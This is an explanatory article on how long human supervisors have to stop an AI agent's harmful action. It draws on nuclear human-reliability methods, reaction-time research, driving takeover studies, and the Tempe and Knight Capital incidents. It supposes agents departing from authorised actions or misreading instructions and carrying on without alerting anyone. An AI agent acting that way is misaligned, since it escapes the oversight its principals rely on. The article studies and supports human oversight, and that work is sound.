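# Measuring how much time people have to stop an AI agent's action

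## What the window is and how to calculate it

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. A person gives the agent a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program or answering email, and the agent works out the steps and takes them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes a loop in which the model infers a next step, calls a function that the surrounding software offers, observes the result, and uses it to choose the following step. Each action taken through software in this way is a tool call. A tool call may run a command on a computer, send an email, edit a file or place an order.

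Some of an agent's actions are mistakes, and the time available to prevent the damage varies widely. A programmer can reverse a bad edit weeks later if the project keeps every earlier version of its files, while a payment may be impossible to reverse within a second. The intervention window is the time between an agent's decision to act and the irreversible point, after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the harm and the action can't be undone. Whether a supervisor can help depends on how long the window is compared with the time they need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight drawn from several disciplines, includes the delay between a warning sign and the possible failure among the factors that limit timely intervention.

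### Two timelines

The agent's side has four events: the decision, the execution of the tool call, the effect on the world, and the point at which the effect becomes irreversible. On the person's side, a signal appears, and the person notices it, understands it, decides to intervene, and presses stop. The agent halts some time after that.

In an invented example, an agent that handles a manager's email decides to send a salary list to the wrong address. The mail program holds every outgoing message briefly before sending it, and the manager's stop button halts the agent and cancels any held messages.

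| Seconds after the decision | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decides to send the message | |
| 1 | Makes the tool call; the message joins the queue | |
| 2 | | An entry appears on the screen |
| 5 | | Notices the entry |
| 10 | | Understands that the address is wrong |
| 12 | | Decides to stop the agent |
| 13 | | Presses stop |
| 15 | Halts; the message is cancelled | |
| 30 | The message would have left: effect and irreversible point | |

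The general formulas are:

- Intervention window: *W* = time of the irreversible point − time of the decision
- Time needed: *T* = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + *L*
- Margin: *M* = *W* − *T*

*L* is the stop latency, the delay between the person's stop command and the moment the agent stops. In the example, *W* is 30 seconds, *T* is 5 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 15 seconds, and the margin is 15 seconds. A negative margin means the person is too late to stop the action. If the mail program sent messages at once, the irreversible point would fall at 1 second and the margin would be −14 seconds.

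The time to notice runs from the agent's decision, so it includes any delay before the signal appears and any period when nobody is looking. Studies that start timing at the signal omit the delay before it, so they can report a quick response even when the signal came after the damage. Stop latency is just as easy to omit, because it begins after the person has acted. An agent that checks for a stop command only between tool calls will finish its current call before stopping, however long that takes.

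Most agents take more than one action. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping, whether it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. A trajectory is the full ordered record of the agent's steps on one task. The divergence step is the first step in a trajectory at which the agent departs from what it was authorised to do. Each harmful step after that has its own irreversible point. If an agent is deleting many files, a stop that comes too late to save the first may still save others, so for a long series of actions it makes sense to measure how much of the harm a stop at a given moment would have prevented.

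### The chance of being in time

Fifteen seconds is the time one person needed on one occasion. The same person will be slower when tired or when the entry is hard to read, and some people are slower than others. A designer needs to know the probability that the time needed, *T*, is shorter than the window, *W*, written P(*T* < *W*). The average margin is a poor guide to this probability.

Suppose that 15 seconds is the median time needed, and that the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail of slow responses. With a spread (sigma) of 0.6, the mean is about 18 seconds, and one response in twenty takes longer than 40 seconds. For a fixed window *w* the chance of being in time is

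P(*T* < *w*) = Φ( ln(*w* / median) / sigma ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A 9-second window gives ln(9/15)/0.6 = −0.85, and Φ(−0.85) is about 0.20: the person is in time on one occasion in five. A 30-second window gives about 0.88. A window of 20 seconds has a positive average margin, 2 seconds, and yet the person is too late almost a third of the time.

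These figures are invented, but nuclear engineers routinely do the same calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), a method for estimating how often operators fail. The method treats the time available and the time required as probability distributions and uses them to calculate *P*t, the chance that the time required is longer. *P*c is the chance that the operators fail for some other reason, such as misreading the situation, even when they have enough time. The overall chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t).

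*IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024), an overview of the commission's tools, reports that lognormal distributions generally fit recorded operator response times better than the alternatives. In one set of experiments, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median reached six, while a factor of two looked reasonable for long tasks. Response times varied most for tasks under about twenty minutes. The tasks in supervising agents are shorter still, so their response times may also vary widely. The invented example above has a factor of 2.7. The right-hand column below keeps the median at 15 seconds and raises the factor to six.

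| Window | Chance of being in time, sigma 0.6 | Chance of being in time, sigma 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 s | 20% | 32% |
| 20 s | 68% | 60% |
| 30 s | 88% | 74% |
| 60 s | 99% | 90% |

A wider spread in response times slightly raises the chance of stopping the action when the window is far too short for most people, because a few people are very quick. It lowers that chance once the window exceeds the median response time. The nuclear data come from trained crews in control rooms, and Chang notes that there is little data for tasks performed elsewhere. Some of the recorded times include crews that began with the wrong procedure and had to go back, although the method's definition of "time required" excludes such cases.

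The window varies too. If it also follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 30 seconds and the same sigma of 0.6, and is independent of the time needed, the chance of being in time falls from 88% to 79%. Nuclear analysts know little about how the time available varies. Chang recommends using fixed values for it until guidance exists, partly because the operators' own actions change it. With agents, independence is doubtful because an agent that works through a list quickly both shortens the window and fills the screen with entries that the supervisor must read.

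All of this assumes that somebody is watching. If a person instead checks on an agent every 20 minutes, and a harmful action with a 5-minute window begins at a time unrelated to those checks, the chance that a check falls inside the window is at most one in four (5/20). If the person then needs a minute to understand the problem and stop the agent, the check must come in the first four minutes, and the chance drops to one in five. In general, the chance is (*W* − *R*)/*I*, where *W* is the window, *R* is the time needed after checking and *I* is the interval between checks, as long as *W* − *R* lies between zero and *I*. Irregular checks do slightly worse. If they come at random, once every 20 minutes on average, the chance that one falls inside the 5-minute window is 22%. To be sure of stopping the action in time, the person would have to check every four minutes, or 15 times an hour instead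 of three. The average would mislead here as well, this time by making the chance of catching the action look too low. The mean wait for the next check is 10 minutes, twice the window, but a check still falls inside the window a quarter of the time.

### Reaction times and long watches

For well over a century, psychologists have measured parts of the time a person needs to respond. The smallest part is the simple reaction time, the time to press a button when anything appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in New Zealand and found a mean of 231 milliseconds. They estimated that detecting the stimulus took about 131 milliseconds of this, after subtracting a movement time based on each person's finger-tapping speed. The equipment accounted for another 18 milliseconds, 11 for the monitor to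 show the image and about 7 for the mouse to register the press. They chose a gaming mouse to keep the delay low, and other computer set-ups can add as much as 100 milliseconds.

People take more than twice as long to respond when they have to choose between two responses. In a companion experiment, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*) showed 1,466 people from the same group of volunteers the letters P and F in blue or orange. Participants pressed one mouse button for a blue P and the other for anything else. The mean response took 550 milliseconds. Subtracting each person's simple reaction time leaves 319 milliseconds, which is the time taken to tell the letters apart and select a response. Letters that shared a colour or a shape with the blue P took about 50 milliseconds longer than the letter that shared neither, and 6.5% of responses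 were wrong. A harmful tool call usually looks much like the harmless ones around it, so the slower, less accurate responses to similar letters are the closer comparison.

Both experiments lasted about five minutes, but people supervising an agent may watch for hours, and attention declines over that time. Norman Mackworth showed this in 1948 in the first major laboratory studies of watchkeeping, in which people looked out for brief and infrequent signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. The longer people watch, the smaller the share of signals they detect and the more slowly they respond. In Mackworth's studies, a break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed signals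 and the slowing.

The decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on detecting the decline from brain recordings. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of monotonous work. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. One account is that watchers become less able to tell signals from non-signals, and another is that they become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. Klein and Feltmate also consider it a serious possibility that people stop looking for a while, which would produce much the same data. In September 2026, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek wrote in *Advances in vigilance research* that the decline is one of the most robust findings in cognitive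 psychology and that its explanation is still an open problem.

A missed signal affects the calculation more than a slow response. Suppose a supervisor late in a watch misses 15% of signals and needs the same time to respond to the rest as in the email example with a 30-second window. The nuclear formula then gives a failure probability of 1 − (0.85 × 0.88), or about 25%, which is twice the 12% calculated from response times alone.

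### Inferring the time to cancel an action

Unlike a reaction time, the time a person takes to cancel an action can't be measured directly, because a successful cancellation produces no response to record. Psychologists infer it with the stop-signal task. A participant presses a left or right key according to the direction of an arrow. On a minority of trials (a quarter in the standard design), a stop signal appears shortly after the arrow and the participant must hold back the press. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) explains how to run the task and analyse its results.

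The analysis uses a model that Logan and Cowan published in 1984. They treated each stop trial as a race between two independent processes, a "go" process that starts when the arrow appears and a "stop" process that starts with the stop signal. The person presses the key only if the "go" process finishes first.

1. On trials without a stop signal, record how long each press takes. This gives the distribution of finishing times for the go process.
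2. On stop trials, record how often the person fails to hold back. Call this share *p*, and the average delay between the arrow and the stop signal *D*.
3. A press escapes when the go process finishes before the stop process does. The stop process starts at *D* and takes an unknown time *S*, so it finishes at *D* + *S*. The share *p* must therefore equal the share of go times shorter than *D* + *S*.
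4. Find the go time that cuts off the fastest share *p* of the distribution. With 200 ordinary trials and *p* at 0.45, it is the 90th fastest. This time is the estimate of *D* + *S*.
5. Subtract *D*. What is left is *S*, the stop-signal reaction time.

*Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control* gives the example of a person who fails to stop on half of the stop trials. The person's median response time on ordinary trials is 300 milliseconds and the average delay before the stop signal is 100 milliseconds, so the time to cancel a press, which can't be observed directly, is 200 milliseconds. Experimenters keep the failure rate near one half by lengthening the delay after each success and shortening it after each failure, often in steps of 50 milliseconds.

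The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that the two processes are independent. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend checking whether presses that escape on stop trials are quicker on average than ordinary presses, as they should be if they come from the fast end of the distribution. If they are slower, researchers should not calculate the stopping time. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* explores versions of the model without the independence assumption. The estimate can also be wrong because on some trials the person's attention is elsewhere and the stop process never starts. The calculation does not distinguish these trials from slow stopping, so it gives a stopping time that is too long.

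The race model applies quite directly to supervising agents. The go process is the agent's progress toward the irreversible point, and the stop process is the person's attempt to stop it. Given a record of how long agents take to reach that point, when each signal appeared and how often supervisors were too late, the same steps would estimate how much time a supervisor needs, without anyone observing the supervisor's thoughts. The estimate would have the same two weaknesses. A fast agent can slow its supervisor, so the two processes are not independent, and a supervisor who was reading something else would be counted as a very slow one.

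The laboratory figures are only a lower bound on the time needed. The participant cancels their own movement, already knows the one circumstance in which to do so, and has seen the signal dozens of times within a few minutes. Verbruggen and colleagues advise experimenters to make the signal conspicuous so that noticing it adds as little as possible to the result. A supervisor has to read an unfamiliar command, work out what it would do, compare that with what the agent was supposed to do, find the control, and wait for the agent to halt. If the whole sequence takes 15 seconds, the half-second that a choice takes in the laboratory is less than 4% of it. Research on automated driving measures something closer to the full sequence, called takeover time, which runs from a request to take control until the driver does so.

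### Alarms in chemical plants

Process engineers make a similar comparison when they design an alarm. Their counterpart of the window is the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* gives the standard definition as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, publishes a widely used guide to alarms.

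*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) shows how engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler estimate the window. They take the value at which the equipment reaches its design limit, subtract the value at which the alarm sounds, and divide by the rate of change. In one example, a gas compressor has an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 10°C a minute (an invented rate), operators would have four minutes. Because real rates are seldom constant, the engineers then simulate the fault and take the time from the result. The standard definition starts at the failure, but this calculation starts at the alarm, so it leaves out any time between the two.

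They compare the process safety time with the operator response time, which has to cover detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines the latter as the time between the alarm and the moment when action is required to prevent the consequences. The term can mislead because it refers to the time allowed for a response, not to how fast any operator is. For alarms that count as a safety layer in their own right, the industry guide recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes. Even 20 minutes is more than two thousand times the mean choice reaction time in the laboratory.

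Akintoye and Harrow applied the test to a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. They simulated three faults: the overheating compressor, rising pressure in the column, and falling liquid at its base. In all three, the process safety time was well below the recommended minimum, and they concluded that the alarms did not work as an independent layer of protection. For such cases, plants also have an automatic safety system with its own sensors and valves, which acts without waiting for an operator. The test gives a blunt but useful rule that a design may not count a person as protection where the window is too short for them to act. Agents have no comparable recommended minimum, and a 20-minute one would rule out a person watching a live feed as a safeguard for most tool calls that take effect at once.

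Having enough time to intervene doesn't help if no signal warns people that they need to. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a fuel tank's high-level alarm didn't sound because a sensor had failed, and the independent switch that should have cut off the flow failed too. The tank overflowed and the fuel exploded.

### Undo and approval

A designer who finds a negative margin can shorten the time needed or lengthen the window. Lengthening the window is often easier, usually by adding an undo function, which delays the point at which the action becomes irreversible. In the email example, holding the message in the queue moved that point from 1 second to 30 seconds. A deleted file that stays in a recycle bin for a month disappears from its folder immediately but has a one-month window, so checking once a day is enough.

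However, an undo counts only for the harm it reverses. Restoring a deleted database recovers the backed-up records but not the orders customers would have placed while the site was down. Recalling a message doesn't help if the recipient has already read it. One action can therefore have several irreversible points, one for each kind of damage, and these may range from seconds to weeks away. A backup also counts only if it survives the agent's action and someone knows how to restore it in the time left.

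When an agent needs approval before acting, it waits until a person or program allows the action, so the window stays open for as long as the answer takes. In the nuclear formula, *P*t falls to zero and only *P*c remains, the chance that the person gives the wrong answer. According to Zhu and Cai, this can happen because requests are too frequent, are too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered, or because people get used to them and approve without thinking. If approval is granted by default after a countdown, the time limit returns and the window equals the countdown.

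Asynchronous monitoring means reviewing an agent's actions while it keeps working or after it has finished, without making it wait. The window for each action closes when that action becomes irreversible. The whole calculation applies, including the wait until somebody looks. When several alarms arrive together, the time each one spends in the queue counts towards the time to notice. If an action takes effect within a second and can't be undone, a person monitoring asynchronously can only find out about it afterwards.

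*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither approving each action nor reviewing actions afterwards is sufficient for agents that act continuously. In its example, an agent handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, and reviewing the pattern afterwards is too coarse to catch what she cares about. The paper proposes that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must hand a matter back to her. Such rules can sort actions by their window, so that those with an early irreversible point wait for approval and the rest go ahead under asynchronous monitoring. This sorting depends on how accurately someone estimates each irreversible point before the agent starts work.

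## Drivers taking over from automated cars

A car with conditional automation drives itself on suitable roads. The driver may read or watch a film, but has to take over when the system meets something it can't handle. Researchers have probably measured this handover more often than any other from a machine to a person. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them published since 2015, covering 4,556 participants.

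### How a takeover experiment runs

Nearly all of these studies took place in driving simulators, which range from a desk with a few monitors to a complete car on a moving platform. The participant practises driving by hand, then switches on the automation and turns to a side task. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), the practice lasted two minutes. Participants then had nothing else to do on some drives, and on others they held a conversation or did a spoken memory task. Other researchers have given people newspapers, emails and videos.

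When the car approaches a blocked lane or faded markings, the system issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol on a display. The time budget is the time from this request until the car would hit the obstacle or the automation would switch off. *Highly automated driving*, a study in which drivers could read a text on a side screen, allowed eight seconds. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of people who had slept in a reclined seat, allowed 30 seconds, after which the car stopped.

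Cameras and sensors record when the driver looks up, touches the wheel, and steers or brakes. *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) gives typical times of under a second for the first look at the road and 1.5 to 1.8 seconds for the first touch of the wheel. Takeover time always starts at the takeover request and ends when the driver first steers or brakes. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies in which drivers could see the obstacle before the request, because it was unclear which of the two the drivers had responded to. Many laboratories count steering or braking as having begun when the wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal is pressed a tenth of the way, but others use different thresholds, which makes results harder to compare.

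### Averages and the slow tail

Mean takeover times in 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In one of the fastest conditions, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds, not much longer than people take to choose between two buttons in a laboratory. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

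To find out what lengthens the time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study and averaged the differences.

| Change in conditions | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |
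| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Older drivers were not consistently slower, and memory tasks that left the eyes and hands free had no clear effect. Most of the studies tested each person several times, so the published averages probably describe people who were better prepared, through practice, than a driver hearing the first request in months.

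Takeover time depends partly on the time budget, which complicates the calculation of the margin. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second one. Drivers with more time check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. An engineer therefore can't calculate the margin by measuring takeover time under one budget and subtracting it from another.

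Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. Their 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and took control when it asked them to. Those who were reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more. Overall, response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). The slowest response shows how long a driver may take when a request doesn't seem urgent. The driver may not have needed that long, since nothing bad would have happened in the meantime. The researchers warned designers against planning for the average. They also warned against using a lead time of about seven seconds, taken from emergency studies, for routine handovers, because it could make drivers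 swerve or brake harshly.

The emergency studies have a slow tail too. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, as in the earlier examples, this ratio implies a sigma of about 0.48. Applied to the overall mean of 2.72 seconds, it gives a median of 2.4 seconds, and these chances of responding in time:

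| Time available | Chance that the driver has responded |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 67% |
| 5 s | 93% |
| 7 s | 98.6% |
| 10 s | 99.8% |

This is a rough fit to pooled averages, and it is too favourable because the studies excluded participants who never responded from their means. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and say their analysis can't be used to set a generally safe time budget.

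Newer research has not produced a single figure either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a systematic review of 100 articles, found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. It also compared the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. Part of the gap may be that test drivers in real cars are usually watching the road. If so, the real-car average would be a poor guide to how quickly owners watching a film would take over.

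### Responding and recovering

A driver who has turned the wheel hasn't necessarily understood the situation. *Is take-over time all that matters?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016) tested this with 79 people in a Mercedes-Benz simulator. Some were writing an email, reading the news or watching a video when the take-over request came, and a control group had no side task. In the main scenario, the lane markings faded in a bend and the driver had four seconds before the automation switched off. As soon as it did, a gust of wind pushed the car to the left for ten seconds.

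The distracted drivers got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group, but steered less accurately. During the gust, drivers in the control group strayed an average of 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 28 for those who had read the news and 29 for those who had watched a video. The researchers concluded that reaching for the wheel is almost a reflex, but that distraction impairs the understanding drivers need next.

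Only 11 people were in the control group, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in response times. More than a third of all drivers did nothing until the four seconds had run out, which makes the comparison less clear. Among those who acted sooner, video watchers took 3.0 seconds and the control group 1.9. An extra 9 centimetres is also a small error in a motorway lane. Still, timing drivers only until their hands touched the wheel would have shown no difference. The drivers' own impressions were no better as a guide, since they rated the email task the most distracting and the video the least.

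Zeeb and colleagues' earlier experiment tested 89 drivers in a more urgent scenario, in which the car ahead changed lanes late and revealed a broken-down vehicle. Drivers who had rarely looked up from their side task were ready to intervene as early as the rest, but they braked later and more often responded inappropriately. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a study of 30 drivers, similarly found that the gap to the car ahead and how sharply that car changed speed affected a measure called takeover control time but not reaction time. Reaction time averaged 3.12 seconds and did not depend on how far the driver could see either.

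Researchers have begun to study the period after the takeover in its own right. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* examines "stabilization time", and *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recorded how 41 drivers used the pedals and wheel in the first seconds after handover. Liang and colleagues make this period a separate term in the time budget:

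Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a designer adds for the driver to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. In ten studies with usable figures, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these numbers, the driver needs more than twice as long after the first response as before it.

However, Liang and colleagues calculated the 6 seconds rather than timing drivers' recovery. They subtracted each study's takeover time from the time budget it recommended, then averaged the results. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the average depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tried. Another study in the review measured this more directly. It compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the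 shortest that kept collisions below a chosen rate.

Recovery also explains why a time budget is longer than the intervention window. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h is seven seconds from a stationary obstacle, and hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second. To stop in time, the driver has to start braking while the obstacle is still 2.4 seconds away at the car's original speed, so the window for a first response is 4.6 seconds. Under the rough distribution above, 9% of drivers would miss this window, compared with 1.4% if they had the full seven seconds to respond. A driver who is free to change lanes has longer.

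### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The alert time in the table comes from *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash published by DeepLearning.AI.

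| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Reclassifies her, including as an unknown object and a bicyclist; fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| About 0.2 | Alerts the operator that it is slowing down | |
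| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

The car was travelling at about 40 mph. At the same braking rate as before, a driver would have had to brake at least 1.3 seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. If that is the irreversible point, the last chance to stop came 4.3 seconds after the first detection. The average simulator driver responds in 2.7 seconds, so an alert at the first detection would have left a margin of about 1.6 seconds. The actual alert came roughly a second after the irreversible point, and the operator responded only about 0.2 seconds after the alert.

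The 4.3 seconds are an upper limit, because the system had detected an object but had not recognised a danger. A car that alerted its operator to every unidentified object would do so constantly. The software that Uber wrote after the crash gives a better estimate. Uber told investigators that it would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). If it had instead alerted a person four seconds before impact, the window would have been 2.7 seconds, and only about three drivers in five would have braked in time. The sensor data was good enough to avoid the crash, but handing the decision to a person would have used most of the time.

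Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when it could only reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator in those cases. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking and, less than five months before the crash, had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact, since she could have seen the pedestrian through the windscreen. But the car didn't signal her to look up while there was still time, whereas drivers received a takeover request in 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

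### Ten seconds for cars, five for weapons

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, specifies what the car does if the driver doesn't take over in time. The system keeps driving after a takeover request. If the driver still hasn't taken over after at least ten seconds, the system may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop. It may begin the manoeuvre immediately if the system or the car has a severe failure.

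Ten seconds is enough for almost everybody who responds in the emergency studies, and is slightly longer than the sum of Liang and colleagues' average takeover time and buffer. It would not be enough for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's newspaper readers, but if they don't respond in time, the car stops. The rule requires the system to detect hazards early. At 120 km/h a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds, and for hazards that appear closer than that, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself.

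Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), applies takeover research to military strikes. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation of a lethal strike and the strike itself. The rule would exclude systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it. Viteznik cites driving studies in which people gained almost no awareness of the situation in less than about three seconds and continued to gain it up to about seven. For the upper limit on the delay, she cites combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in position data made it harder to tell friend from enemy.

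The driving evidence supports the claim that three seconds is too short, but gives much less support to the claim that five is enough. By the rough calculation above, about 93% of drivers have begun to respond after five seconds, but that means turning a wheel, which the recovery studies show people can do before they understand what is happening. Liang and colleagues tabulate recommended time budgets from eleven studies. Ten of the budgets are seven seconds or more, and one is five. All eleven studies concern people who can see the road and have a few familiar responses to choose from. An officer reviewing a strike has to judge whether the machine has identified the target correctly, often with little evidence beyond what the machine supplies.

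In ARI's own example, from the 2003 Iraq war, the operator of a US Patriot missile battery also had too little time, with less than ten seconds before the battery shot down an allied Tornado aircraft. Viteznik acknowledges that five seconds would not have solved this problem and presents that figure as a minimum that commanders can raise.

How much protection the five-second floor gives depends on what happens if the officer does nothing. If the strike goes ahead unless somebody objects, the officer has only five seconds to stop it, and when officers take longer, strikes go ahead unreviewed. If the strike needs a person's approval, a slow officer only delays it, and the floor prevents hasty approvals. Five seconds is a sensible minimum for that purpose, although officers may not use the time to think. The proposal doesn't specify which arrangement would apply.

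### Applying the results to software agents

The general patterns in these results probably apply to people supervising software agents better than the exact times do. Some people will respond much more slowly than average, and most will be slower when they are busy with something else or haven't had a warning for months. Response times measured with a long deadline will not predict those under a short one. Tests that begin with an alert will also miss cases like Tempe, where the alert came late, and an agent that has misread its instructions will often carry on without sending one.

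We shouldn't expect the 2.7-second figure to hold for people supervising AI agents. Drivers have practised braking and steering for years, and most hazards are visible as soon as they look up. A supervisor who looks up from other work has to read a command or a list of steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents also make supervision harder by adapting and by delegating work to other agents. Delegation speeds up activity and leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. The paper concludes that the presence of an operator is not evidence of oversight.

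Unlike a car at motorway speed, an agent can often wait for approval. Recovery is also less urgent, because a stopped agent doesn't need steering. But the person still has to find out which steps the agent completed and whether any are half done. A measurement that ends when the agent stops leaves out that work, just as takeover time leaves out the steering after the driver takes over.

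## Two trading errors and how long they took to stop

In automated trading, recovery can be the expensive part, because a firm that stops a faulty program still owns whatever the program bought. Trading errors are unusually well documented because firms and exchanges record when each order was sent, and regulators publish timelines of the worst cases. The programs that went wrong at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 followed fixed rules and were not AI agents. But the people responsible had the same job as an agent's supervisor, which was to realise that software was doing something nobody wanted and stop it while the losses grew.

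### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send those to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held old code that kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete, and a setting in a new type of order switched that code on.

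The fullest public account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight. The time of the phone call in the table comes from a press report quoted on the technology site Slashdot.

| New York time | Knight's systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Send 97 emails about the fault | Nobody acts on them |
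| 9:30 | The market opens and the unintended trading begins | Senior staff see a large position building up |
| About 9:35 | | Exchange officials phone Knight |
| Until about 10:15 | Keep sending orders | Technology staff look for the cause; one attempted fix makes the fault worse |
| About 10:15 | Stop sending orders | |

In those 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million.

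The first signal came 89 minutes before the first unintended trade, when some customers' orders for trading before the market opened set off automatic emails. These named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code. Anyone who had traced the error to the eighth server in that time could have taken the server out of use before Knight lost any money. The time available to stop the fault as a whole was much longer than the 20 to 30 minutes that chemical plants allow for responding to an alarm, although the time to stop any single order was far too short for a person.

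It is less clear whether anyone was likely to use that window. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they arrived, and a message that something is "disabled" does not sound urgent. The SEC did not report how many similar emails staff received on an ordinary day.

People noticed the problem quickly after the market opened. Senior staff saw the position on a monitoring screen, although the screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the account's $2 million limit. The unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so no person could have enforced that limit by watching. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, which was when staff most needed it to be accurate. Outside Knight, the data firm Nanex, quoted in *Nanex: Speed Kills* (2012), had alarms going off for hundreds of stocks from the opening bell. Even if Knight's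 managers realized that something was wrong only when the exchange phoned, it took them about five minutes to notice.

That leaves about 40 minutes for diagnosis, decision and stopping. Diagnosis probably took most of it, since the SEC describes staff still searching for the source while the orders went out. The position appeared in an account that also held trades from other sources, so staff couldn't tell from the account that the router was responsible. They looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to two people briefed on the matter who spoke to Bloomberg News (*Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*). At some point staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old code active there too, and further customer orders triggered it.

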